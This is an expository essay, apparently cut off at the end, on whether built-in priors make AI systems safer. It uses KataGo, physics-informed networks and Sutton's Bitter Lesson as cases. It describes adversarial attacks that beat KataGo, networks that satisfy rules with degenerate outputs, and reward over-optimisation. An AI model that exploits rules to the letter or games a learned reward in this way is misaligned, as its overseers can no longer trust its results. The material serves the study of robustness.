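# Does building human knowledge into AI systems make them safer, or only constrain them for a time?

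## What it means to build knowledge in, and what would count as safer

Machine learning makes computer programs from examples. Engineers choose a general form for the program, usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs fit the data. Often the engineers already know something about the task, such as a law of physics, a symmetry, or a limit that no output should cross. They can let the network learn this from the data or build it in. Researchers usually call such built-in knowledge a prior.

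People have long expected that building human knowledge into an AI system will make it more reliable, because a system that has to respect a known law cannot fail in the ways that law rules out. They have also expected the knowledge to help only while data and computers are scarce, until a bigger system that learns everything for itself overtakes the one with knowledge built in. Both could be true, because the first expectation is about safety and the second is about performance. Much depends on where in the system the knowledge sits.

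### Where the knowledge goes: a thrown ball

The survey *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) divides the learning process into the training data, the set of functions the system could represent, the learning algorithm and the finished system. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes how people can put knowledge into each part. It helps to add rewards to that list and to distinguish correcting an output from checking it.

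Suppose a network has to predict the path of a thrown ball. Without air resistance, the ball's height at time t is

h(t) = h₀ + v₀t − ½gt²,

where h₀ is the starting height, v₀ the upward speed at release and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². A network with no physics built in must get this curve from footage, which is harder than it looks. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) examined balls dropping in AI-generated video and found that no model reproduced Earth's gravity. The balls fell too slowly, larger models were no more accurate, and changing the prompt did not help.

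The lightest remedy is to change the training data. Engineers can simulate thousands of throws with the formula, or add a mirror image of every clip, since a throw to the left follows the same law as a throw to the right. But a network trained on data that follow a law may not learn that law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. When they then trained it a little further to output forces, its answers implied a law of gravity that looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one slice of the data to another.

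*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) puts the missing knowledge into the architecture. The earlier transformer had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to keep small errors from piling up, and shortened the history of positions given to the model. The transformer fitted ellipses to the whole path, as Kepler did, when the history was long, but formed internal representations of force when it was short. A short history is also enough to predict the thrown ball's height. If Δ is the time between frames, the next height is twice the current height, minus the previous height, minus gΔ². An architecture that admits only two frames leaves the network little else to learn.

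Knowledge can also go into the training loss, the number that training reduces. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) filmed 65 tosses of a pillow and trained a network to find its height in each frame without giving it the correct heights. Their loss measured how far five successive outputs lay from the nearest parabola with gravity's curvature. On new images, the outputs had a 90.1% correlation with heights measured by hand, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels and about 12% for random guesses.

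A reward can also build in knowledge when a system learns by having its attempts scored. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) turned Newton's laws into a score for a video generator that had already finished its main training. Thrown objects in its videos then kept a steady horizontal speed and fell in a smooth arc. A coherent parabola had been hard to get with ordinary further training.

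The last two places are after the network. A correction step replaces the network's proposed path with the nearest path that fits the formula. An outside checker is a separate program that accepts or rejects the proposed path depending on whether it fits the formula. Unlike the correction step, which always returns an answer, the checker may leave the user without one.

### Soft and hard constraints

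With a rule in the loss, training minimises a sum:

total loss = data loss + λ × rule violation.

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes breaking the rule. Training will accept a slight violation of the law of gravity if the better fit to shaky footage outweighs the penalty. Such a rule is a soft constraint, and it acts only during training. *HardNet++* (2026) points out that it guarantees nothing about the outputs once the system is in use.

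A hard constraint holds for every output, because the architecture or a correction step enforces it. In *Pinet* (2025), the network's final layer projects the earlier layers' output onto the allowed set, so the rule and the objective no longer compete. The method requires a set that engineers can assemble from convex pieces, meaning shapes without dents. *HardNet++* also handles curved, nonlinear rules. It makes repeated small corrections that bring the output as close as desired to satisfying the rule, provided certain mathematical conditions hold.

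Enforcing a rule does not make it true. Air resistance keeps a real ball from following a perfect parabola, and a shuttlecock hardly follows one at all. Projecting predictions onto perfect parabolas would spoil every good prediction of a shuttlecock's flight, while a soft constraint would let the data override the equation. A hard constraint is worth using to the extent that people are sure the rule they wrote is correct.

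### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against building knowledge in is a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back on seventy years of AI research and finds the same story in four steps:

1. Researchers write what they know into their systems.
2. It always helps at first, and it is satisfying.
3. Later the gains level off, and the knowledge starts to get in the way.
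4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite direction, by spending more computation on search and learning.

In chess, deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 while most specialists were still trying to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed twenty years later, and AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained facts about phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper. His drastic advice is to build in no notions of space, objects or symmetries, only methods that can discover such things. Yet he acknowledges that modern vision networks still have a few invariances built in, including convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears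 in an image.

Sutton's essay does not discuss safety. He judges methods by games won, words recognised and the pace of progress. A program can outperform others on all of these measures and still fail on an unusual input, and Kasparov's defeat does not show whether anyone could explain the machine's moves. Sutton is also writing about knowledge of how to do a task well. A speed limit on a robot arm is there for safety, and nobody expects it to improve the arm's performance. Nothing in the essay suggests that the older systems, which relied heavily on built-in knowledge, were safe.

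### Replies to Sutton

Rogers (2026), in the ICLR blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge Sutton means. Chess and Go programs can generate their own data by playing, but text has to come from people, so language models rely on a great deal of human knowledge as well as computation. Sutton partly agrees. In a 2025 interview that Rogers quotes, he describes these models as also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, make a parallel point about logic and grammar. Networks now combine ideas in ways that once seemed to require built-in symbols, but they learned to do it from data that symbolic systems had produced.

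This reply has mixed implications for safety. Rogers adds that scale has left researchers with less control over the knowledge that goes into a model, and that nobody knows which of the rarer patterns it has picked up. By contrast, an engineer can at least read an equation in a loss function.

Another reply is that priors persist in other forms. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers to see whether language models can stand in for architectures designed for a particular kind of data, and concluded that the structural assumptions had mostly moved to other parts of the system. For example, the builders of the protein model SaProt added symbols for three-dimensional shape to its vocabulary after sequences alone proved insufficient. Chemists reattached graph-based tools to text-based models that kept mishandling rings and branches. Rezaee also distinguishes eight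 senses in which one system can "replace" another, and a system that matches another's accuracy may not match its robustness. Rezaee, the review's only author, screened the papers alone, covered only language-based systems, and does not claim that the pattern is universal.

Recent experiments support specialised designs, though at a small scale. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 language models of 40 to 120 million parameters and found that tuning one component of the network to the type of text improved results on all seven datasets. It is not yet known whether the benefit lasts in larger models. Sutton expects built-in knowledge to help at first, so the result does not yet count against his essay.

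Hoogland's essay *The Sweet Lesson* accepts Sutton's argument and concludes that safety methods should also improve as computation grows. Candidates include models that reason about written principles before they answer; debates between AI assistants that become more informative the longer they run; Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", whose risk estimates are meant to improve with computing time; and tools that explain a network's most important features first. By this standard a fixed rule looks weak, because it does not improve with the system around it. Hoogland adds that the ideal limit of the method must itself be safe. One reader's comment shows why this condition matters. When training optimizes a model hard for a learned reward, the reward keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall, although larger reward models narrow the gap. More computation helps if the target is right,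 and setting the target still takes human knowledge.

### Two kinds of advantage

Whether a prior will last is partly a question about a curve. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as resources grow, and a common form is

L = F·C^(−γ),

where L is the error, C the computation spent on training, and F and γ are constants. Plotted on logarithmic axes it is a straight line: F sets the height and γ, the scaling exponent, sets the slope. A prior can change either. With made-up numbers:

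| Computation C | No prior (F = 1, γ = 0.1) | Prior that halves F | Prior that doubles γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Halving F halves the error at every scale. In this example, a system without the prior can match that by using about a thousand times the computation. Doubling γ gives an advantage that grows with scale, so the system without the prior needs an ever larger multiple of the computation to keep up. Sutton's third step would be either a prior that lowers both F and γ, so that the system without it eventually does better, or a false rule that keeps the error above some minimum.

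In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) use measurements on forces between atoms to dispute the common view that a choice of architecture changes only F. There is theory for both possibilities. In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) calculated how much a symmetry helps kernel regression, a learning method simpler than most neural networks. The error in kernel regression falls roughly as n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where n is the number of examples, s measures how smooth the target is, and d is the dimension of the problem.

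The distance a ball travels from a fixed starting point has both a finite and a continuous symmetry. Mirror symmetry is finite, with two elements, so building it in makes each recorded throw count as two but does not change the exponent. The distance also does not depend on the compass direction of the throw, which is a continuous symmetry. Building that in removes a dimension by reducing the three components of the launch velocity to a speed and an angle. With s = 3, the exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

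### Three tests of safety

A lower L means only a lower average error on familiar inputs. Vafa and colleagues' transformer would have scored well on that measure. Judging whether a system is safer requires three other tests.

One sense of "safer" is accuracy out of distribution, meaning on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a system trained on balls thrown on Earth can adapt to a ball thrown on the Moon if its built-in formula leaves g as a quantity to estimate. If the architecture fixes g at 9.8 m/s², every prediction for the Moon will be wrong but still look smooth and plausible.

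Another is resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs someone has chosen to make the system fail. Suppose a pattern painted on the ball causes the network to track a spectator's hat. A correction step will then return a perfect parabola for the hat. Rezaee recommends measuring the largest change in output under any transformation that should make no difference, such as rotating the whole scene. The largest change, rather than the average, is close to what an attacker looks for. Only two studies in the review had reported anything similar.

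The remaining test is oversight, meaning people's ability to see why a system acts as it does, predict what it will do and correct it. An engineer can find g in a formula and change it. In an ordinary network, the same fact may be spread over thousands of weights or be absent, and Vafa and colleagues had to build a probe to find out which. A prior may do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a single safety score would hide important differences.

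### Four fates of built-in knowledge

As systems grow, a prior may keep helping, or it may become redundant because a larger model learns the same thing without it. To tell which, Rezaee proposes subtracting the specialised system's error from the general system's at each size and checking whether the gap closes. The same method works for errors on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, where the result may differ.

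*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) offers limited evidence that built-in knowledge can be redundant. A video model learned a nonlinear law of swinging motion with no physics in its loss, even though the nonlinear terms made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in training. The same model could not make an object swing from a single frame. So a physics loss might be unnecessary for learning the law, even if the model still needs help working out the state of the scene.

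Built-in knowledge is overridden when the learned part of the system violates or undoes it. Soft constraints, such as a training penalty, are the ones at risk. For example, if a model is trained to predict a ball's motion with a penalty for violating gravity, and is then trained further on cartoons without that penalty, it may well learn that balls hang in the air.

A system can also obey a built-in rule to the letter while missing its purpose. Stewart and Ermon ran into this when they moved from tracking pillows to tracking a man walking across the frame. Their rule was that his position must change at a constant speed. The network satisfied it by outputting the same number for every image, a constant speed of zero, and did so every time until they added terms that rewarded varied outputs within a fixed range. A hard constraint, which enforces a rule on every output, keeps the rule from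 being overridden, but it would not have prevented this failure because the constant output already complied.

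## Go programs: human knowledge removed, weaknesses left behind

Go is one of Sutton's main examples. Between 2015 and 2017, the best Go programs grew stronger as their designers removed human knowledge from them. Researchers have since attacked a program descended from them, and the results show that a program can play very well and still be far from safe.

Two players, one with black stones and the other with white, take turns placing a stone on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points touching a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever holds more of the board at the end wins.

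### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on the full board, learned from people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its policy network, which proposes promising moves, and its value network, which estimates who will win. A tree search used both to look ahead. The paper reports that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

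According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so AlphaGo had to get its knowledge from databases of games. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts. The program also received a few hand-designed descriptions of each position.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed both in 2017. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and saw only the stones on the board and the recent moves. Its single network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v, an estimate of the result. Training repeats a loop:

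1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it simulates 1,600 continuations, each time following the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value the search has found after that move. U is a bonus that grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search tries it.
2. The search counts how often it tried each move. These counts give new probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does.
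3. The rules decide the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term corrects the network's estimates of who is winning, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search.

The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger. The search gives AlphaGo Zero examples of better moves than its network would choose alone, which AlphaGo had received from human experts.

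After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the limits of human knowledge no longer hold the method back. But the new program also had a better network design, which added about 1,200 Elo points. On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. Master reached 4,858 points, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training and beat Master 89–11. So human knowledge held the program back by something like 300 points, much less than the 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee suggests.

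AlphaGo Zero still had some knowledge built in. It was given the rules, its convolutional network matched the grid of the board, and it used the symmetry of Go under rotation and reflection to turn each position into eight training examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) dropped the symmetries so that one algorithm, AlphaZero, could learn Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. In chess, it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program that evaluated positions using handcrafted features.

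The symmetries therefore seem unnecessary, at least for a team with 5,000 specialised chips, which can generate more games to make up for the lost training examples. The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the symmetries, because AlphaZero also used twice as many positions in each training step.

### KataGo puts some knowledge back

Few people have 5,000 chips. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, presented KataGo, an open program that passed the strength of an earlier replica of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo also starts from random play and uses no human games, but its network receives several hand-designed inputs:

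- stones whose group has one, two or three liberties;
- stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a chain of forced moves that may run across the whole board;
- "pass-alive" areas, which their owner would keep even after passing on every turn;
- moves that are illegal because they would repeat an earlier position;
- the parity of the board size and of komi, the points White receives for moving second.

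Such inputs might help with ladders, for example, which beginners learn early but AlphaGo Zero mastered only late in its training.

Wu tested how much this knowledge helped by training a version without the inputs and without two small rules that shorten the endgame. After about two days, its rating was 1,168, compared with 1,329 for the full program, and it had needed about 1.55 times as much training as the full program to reach that level. Wu also put Go knowledge into the loss by making the network predict the final score and the owner of each point. Leaving that out weakened the program slightly more. Wu concludes that game-specific inputs are far from obsolete despite AlphaZero's success, though two-day runs cannot show whether the advantage would last.

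### Beating KataGo without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and it used the network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

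The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed too soon, while stray enemy stones still kept some of its territory from counting under the rules it had trained on. It made this mistake even though its inputs included pass-alive areas.

Wang and colleagues responded with a hard constraint that stopped KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule is wrong in a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. The constrained KataGo has to play in such a position and loses a game that the original wins by passing. Another adversary learned to set up this situation repeatedly.

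Training against the constrained version also produced a much more serious attack, the cyclic attack. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and its own stones join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works on KataGo without the constraint:

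| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is better than any human when it searches a little over 128 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search helps, but slowly. In five positions from games KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

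Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary plays poorly and ranked as a novice on a public Go server. An amateur can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the amateur. No single rating can represent that loop. An Elo score summarises results against a pool of opponents, so it measures average strength. Worst-case reliability depends on the opponent the program handles worst, which may never appear in normal play. Players had used KataGo for about three years without exploiting this flaw, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

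People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several more top programs.

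### What the hand-designed inputs did not prevent

KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups is poor evidence that removing human knowledge causes such failures, even though people quickly learn to see the danger to these groups. KataGo has more Go knowledge built in than AlphaZero had, including knowledge of liberties, which it seems to get wrong here. Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that information travels around the ring inside the network, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe.

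The liberty input probably comes too late to correct this, because it marks a group only when three or fewer liberties remain, and a ring can be beyond saving before then. In one of Pelrine's games, the bot's ring still had several liberties when it could no longer be saved, nearly 40 moves before the capture.

Hand-designed inputs worked better on flaws that people already knew about. Wang and colleagues credit the ladder input with solving a problem that still affects other Go programs, and the liberty input with reducing another. But someone has to know about a flaw before writing an input for it, and the researchers did not know about the ring until their adversary found it.

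Programs that follow the AlphaZero recipe more closely, such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, also lose to the cyclic attack, so the weakness occurs both with and without KataGo's extra inputs. It is an open question whether the inputs make the weakness rarer. Answering it would require training the same program with and without them and attacking both versions equally hard, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

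The evidence on oversight is mixed. Anyone who plays Go can understand the flaw and predict when it will appear, but finding it inside the network is harder. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a stone or two, just enough to break the ring. They found large differences in a few channels of the network's 26th layer, but suspect that the error begins earlier.

### Attempts at repair

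In December 2022, Wu tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning against KataGo with search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two repairs of their own. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence, since the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the attack is easy to explain. The first of their repairs alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to withstand it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

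| Repair | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same repair | Cyclic, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
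| Same repair | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The extra training made KataGo harder to beat, as the 4% figure shows. But every repaired program still lost often to some attacker, and the newly trained attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its target.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones in a position where KataGo would have to capture one back immediately. The rule against repeating a position forbids that recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its hand-designed inputs correctly marks exactly those moves as illegal, but the network did not use the input well when looking ahead.

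The transformer was a test of a different piece of built-in knowledge, convolution. Wu had suggested that convolution leads the network to judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones. If so, removing it should have removed the weakness. The transformer, which plays at the level of top humans when it searches 32,768 positions per move, lost to the same kind of attack. When searching 512 positions, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

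Of the causes they have not ruled out, they most suspect self-play, which had made human games unnecessary. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never learn that a ring of stones is in danger. Training on human games again might not help, because rings are very rare in normal play.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and they think training against enough different attacks could make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is the computation needed to find those attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

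## Physics-informed neural networks: an equation added to the training loss

Go programs could do without human games because they could generate as many games as they needed. For engineers who study heat, air or water, measurements are often scarce and expensive, but physicists worked out the governing law long ago. The law is usually a partial differential equation, which relates how a quantity changes over time to how it changes from place to place. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, learns from this equation instead of most, and sometimes all, of the data.

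### How the method works

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data*, trace the standard form of the method to a 2019 paper by Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis. The network takes a position x and a time t and returns u(x,t), for example the temperature at that place and moment. Training minimises a weighted sum:

L = λ_E·L_E + λ_I·L_I + λ_B·L_B + λ_D·L_D.

- L_E is the average squared residual of the equation. The residual is what is left over after substituting u into the equation, and it is zero for an exact solution.
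- L_I is the average squared error in the initial condition, the known state at the start.
- L_B is the average squared error in the boundary condition, which says what happens at the edges.
- L_D is the average squared mismatch with measurements, if there are any.

Training evaluates L_E only at a finite set of sampled points. Software can differentiate the network at any point, so the method does not need the grid that most ordinary solvers need.

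The equation is a soft constraint here, and the network represents the solution to a single problem. If the initial condition changes, training has to start again.

### A wrong answer that satisfies the equation

A standard test is the convection equation,

u_t + βu_x = 0,

where u_t and u_x are the rates of change of u in time and space. It describes a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape. If the pattern starts as sin x on a loop of length 2π, the solution is sin(x − βt).

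The function u = 0 never changes, so both terms of the equation vanish and the residual is zero everywhere. It also meets the boundary condition, which only requires the two ends of the loop to agree. It fails only the initial condition, where its mean squared error is the average of sin² x, or ½. This useless answer has a loss of 0.5 when every weight is 1, and only 0.005 when λ_I is set to 0.01. A small loss or residual is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

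The true solution has a loss of zero, so training does not have to compromise between the equation and the initial condition. It can still end up in the wrong place. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained a small network on this problem at several speeds and found that its errors grew with β:

| β | Error with ordinary training | Error with gradual training |
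|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

In gradual training, the same network learned a slow wave first and then faster ones. This shows that the network was large enough to represent the solution and that the difficulty was in training it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that the loss became harder to minimise as β or the weight on the equation grew. Lowering that weight made training easier, but the network then violated the equation. They concluded that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, was getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

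### Precision or overfitting?

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because plain networks succeeded on the same kind of problem in two later papers. The papers give conflicting explanations for the earlier failures.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, blame rounding. Most neural networks use single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. The usual optimiser for PINNs stops when its changes fall below 10⁻⁷, but single precision cannot register a change that small to a number near 1, so the optimiser stops too soon. Xu and colleagues took a network that had failed, switched it to double precision, which keeps about sixteen digits, and resumed training. The loss fell slowly, the error fell steeply, and there was no loss barrier between the wrong answer and the right one. They also tested two specialised architectures that had avoided the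 failure, and both failed when the precision was slightly lower.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, attribute the failures to overfitting at the sampled points. Their failed network for β = 50 returned zero over most of the domain. Where the residual was large, it was lower at the sampled points than between them.

The function u = g(t)·sin(x − βt), where g starts at 1 and later falls to 0, shows how this can happen. Substituting it into the equation leaves the residual g′(t)·sin(x − βt), which is zero whenever g is not changing. Suppose g falls entirely between two neighbouring rows of sampled points and is level at the rows themselves. Then u meets the initial and boundary conditions and has no residual at any sampled point, so its loss is exactly zero, even though u is zero everywhere after g falls.

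Langer (2026), in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants*, proves that the problem is general. If a sufficiently wide network can minimise the loss, it can do so in infinitely many ways, whichever points the engineers sample. Some of these minimisers are arbitrarily far from the true solution.

Andersen and Matsubara's remedy is to penalise the slope of the residual as well as its size, so that a narrow dip at a sampled point no longer looks good. This alone rescued the convection problem in single precision. Double precision alone did not rescue a wave equation with only 144 sampled points, but adding the penalty did. Combining the two gave the smallest errors:

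| Equation | Single precision | Double precision | Double precision and slope penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 69% | 0.6% | 0.0005% |
| Reaction (growth that levels off) | 98% | 2.7% | 0.001% |
| Wave | 27% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Allen–Cahn (sharp boundaries between two states) | 97% | 1.6% | 0.01% |

The first two columns show results from Xu and colleagues, who used more than 10,000 points. The last column comes from Andersen and Matsubara, who used 444 to 4,396 points and a differently shaped network, so the slope penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

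Both explanations seem to be partly right. Xu and colleagues changed the outcome by changing the precision while keeping the points fixed, which overfitting alone does not explain. Andersen and Matsubara changed it by adding a penalty at the same precision, so rounding cannot be the whole explanation either. They also accept that the failure on the Allen–Cahn equation is mainly an optimisation problem, because in single precision the loss stayed high at both sampled and unsampled points, which double precision fixed.

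The function with the hidden fall clearly bypasses the built-in knowledge while obeying the equation wherever training checks it, much as the network in the first section tracked a walking man by always giving the same position. A hard constraint would not help in either case. The slope penalty makes such functions harder to reach but does not rule them out, since g could also be level in a small neighbourhood of each row.

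The equation is still useful for oversight because people can use it to check a finished network at new points without any measurements. Andersen and Matsubara did this at 10,000 random points. Whenever a network had failed, the loss at these points stayed high even though the training loss was low. They had not seen anyone in the field compare these two losses before. The check must also cover the initial condition, because u = 0 satisfies the equation everywhere and would otherwise pass.

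### Comparison with ordinary solvers

Solving the convection equation correctly is a modest achievement, since its solution can be written on one line. For harder equations, the main alternatives to these networks are numerical methods that engineers have refined for decades. One is the finite element method, which divides the domain into small pieces and approximates the solution with a simple function on each.

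Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, cite a controlled study by Grossmann and colleagues (2024) in which PINNs did not beat the finite element method on time and accuracy combined, although a trained network could take less computation to evaluate. They also find that no version of the method is consistently best. In a benchmark of eleven variants on 18 tasks, eight different variants came first on at least one task.

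Many claims that machine learning beats standard solvers rest on unfair comparisons. Huang and colleagues report an audit by McGreivy and Hakim (2024) of 76 papers that made this claim for equations related to fluids. Sixty of the papers (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning one that was too easy to beat. The audit covered machine learning in general, not only PINNs.

Neural operators, a related technique, learn from many solved examples and can then solve new cases quickly without retraining. But an ordinary solver usually has to produce those examples, which takes computation. Huang and colleagues calculate that a 440-fold speedup in the showcase application of one well-known neural operator shrinks to about 1.5-fold when all the computation is counted. In their own test on flow through porous material, a neural operator with an error below 1% had to solve more than 30,000 new cases before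 it saved any computation.

PINNs are more attractive when a grid would have too many points to compute. A grid with ten points along each axis has a thousand points in three dimensions and ten billion in ten. Langer lists handling many dimensions among the method's strengths, along with handling shapes that are hard to divide into pieces, but adds that PINNs often do badly on complex shapes in practice.

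Langer also studies a hybrid that replaces the network's exact derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points, as a simple, older kind of solver does. If that solver has a unique solution, a hybrid network with zero loss must match that solution at every grid point, though it may still be wrong between them. On one problem with a difficult boundary, the standard PINN could fail to converge, but the hybrid solved it. The hybrid's reliability comes largely from the older solver's method.

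### Inferring what nobody measured

So far the equation and the starting state have been fully known, but the case for PINNs is stronger when some of that information is missing. Suppose the wave's speed, β, is unknown, but a few sensors have recorded the passing wave. Training can adjust β together with the network's weights until the network's output fits both the equation and the readings. A sensor at x = 0 would record −sin(βt), so β can be calculated from the frequency of its signal. Inferring β from the readings is an example of an inverse problem. A related task, data assimilation, is to reconstruct the whole state of a system over time from scattered measurements.

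The equation has a different role in these problems. It connects the readings from three sensors to the wave between them, which the readings alone don't constrain. The readings in turn rule out the solution u = 0, which doesn't fit the data. To find an unknown quantity, the engineer only needs to add it to the numbers that training adjusts. Langer used the hybrid method in this way to infer, from noisy data, a parameter of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of viscous fluids.

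Huang and colleagues point out that inverse problems already have mature solution methods, and that a claim that PINNs have an advantage here is weaker if it leaves those methods out of the comparison. The accuracy of inferred quantities also depends on the equation being right. If the real wave fades as it travels and the equation has no term for fading, training may distort the estimate of β to compensate.

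### The search for unstable singularities

The most impressive result from PINNs comes from mathematics, where the equation is correct by definition. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) looked for singularities, or blow-ups, in the equations of idealised fluids. In a singularity, a smooth flow develops infinite gradients in a finite time. A stable singularity still forms if the starting state changes slightly, but an unstable one forms only if the starting state is perfectly tuned. Ordinary simulations move forward in small time steps, and the rounding errors are enough to prevent an unstable singularity from forming.

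The search therefore removes time from the problem. The researchers assume that the flow keeps the same shape as it shrinks towards the blow-up at t = 1, and they rescale distance to match:

y = x / (1 − t)^(1 + r).

In the coordinate y, the shape does not change over time, so the task is to find a shape and a scaling rate r that together satisfy the rescaled equations. Smooth shapes seem to exist only for isolated values of r.

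There were no examples to learn from, because nobody had seen most of these solutions. There was also a familiar trap: a flow that is zero everywhere satisfies the rescaled equations too. Wang, Bennani and colleagues guarded against such trivial answers by building what they knew about the solution into the network:

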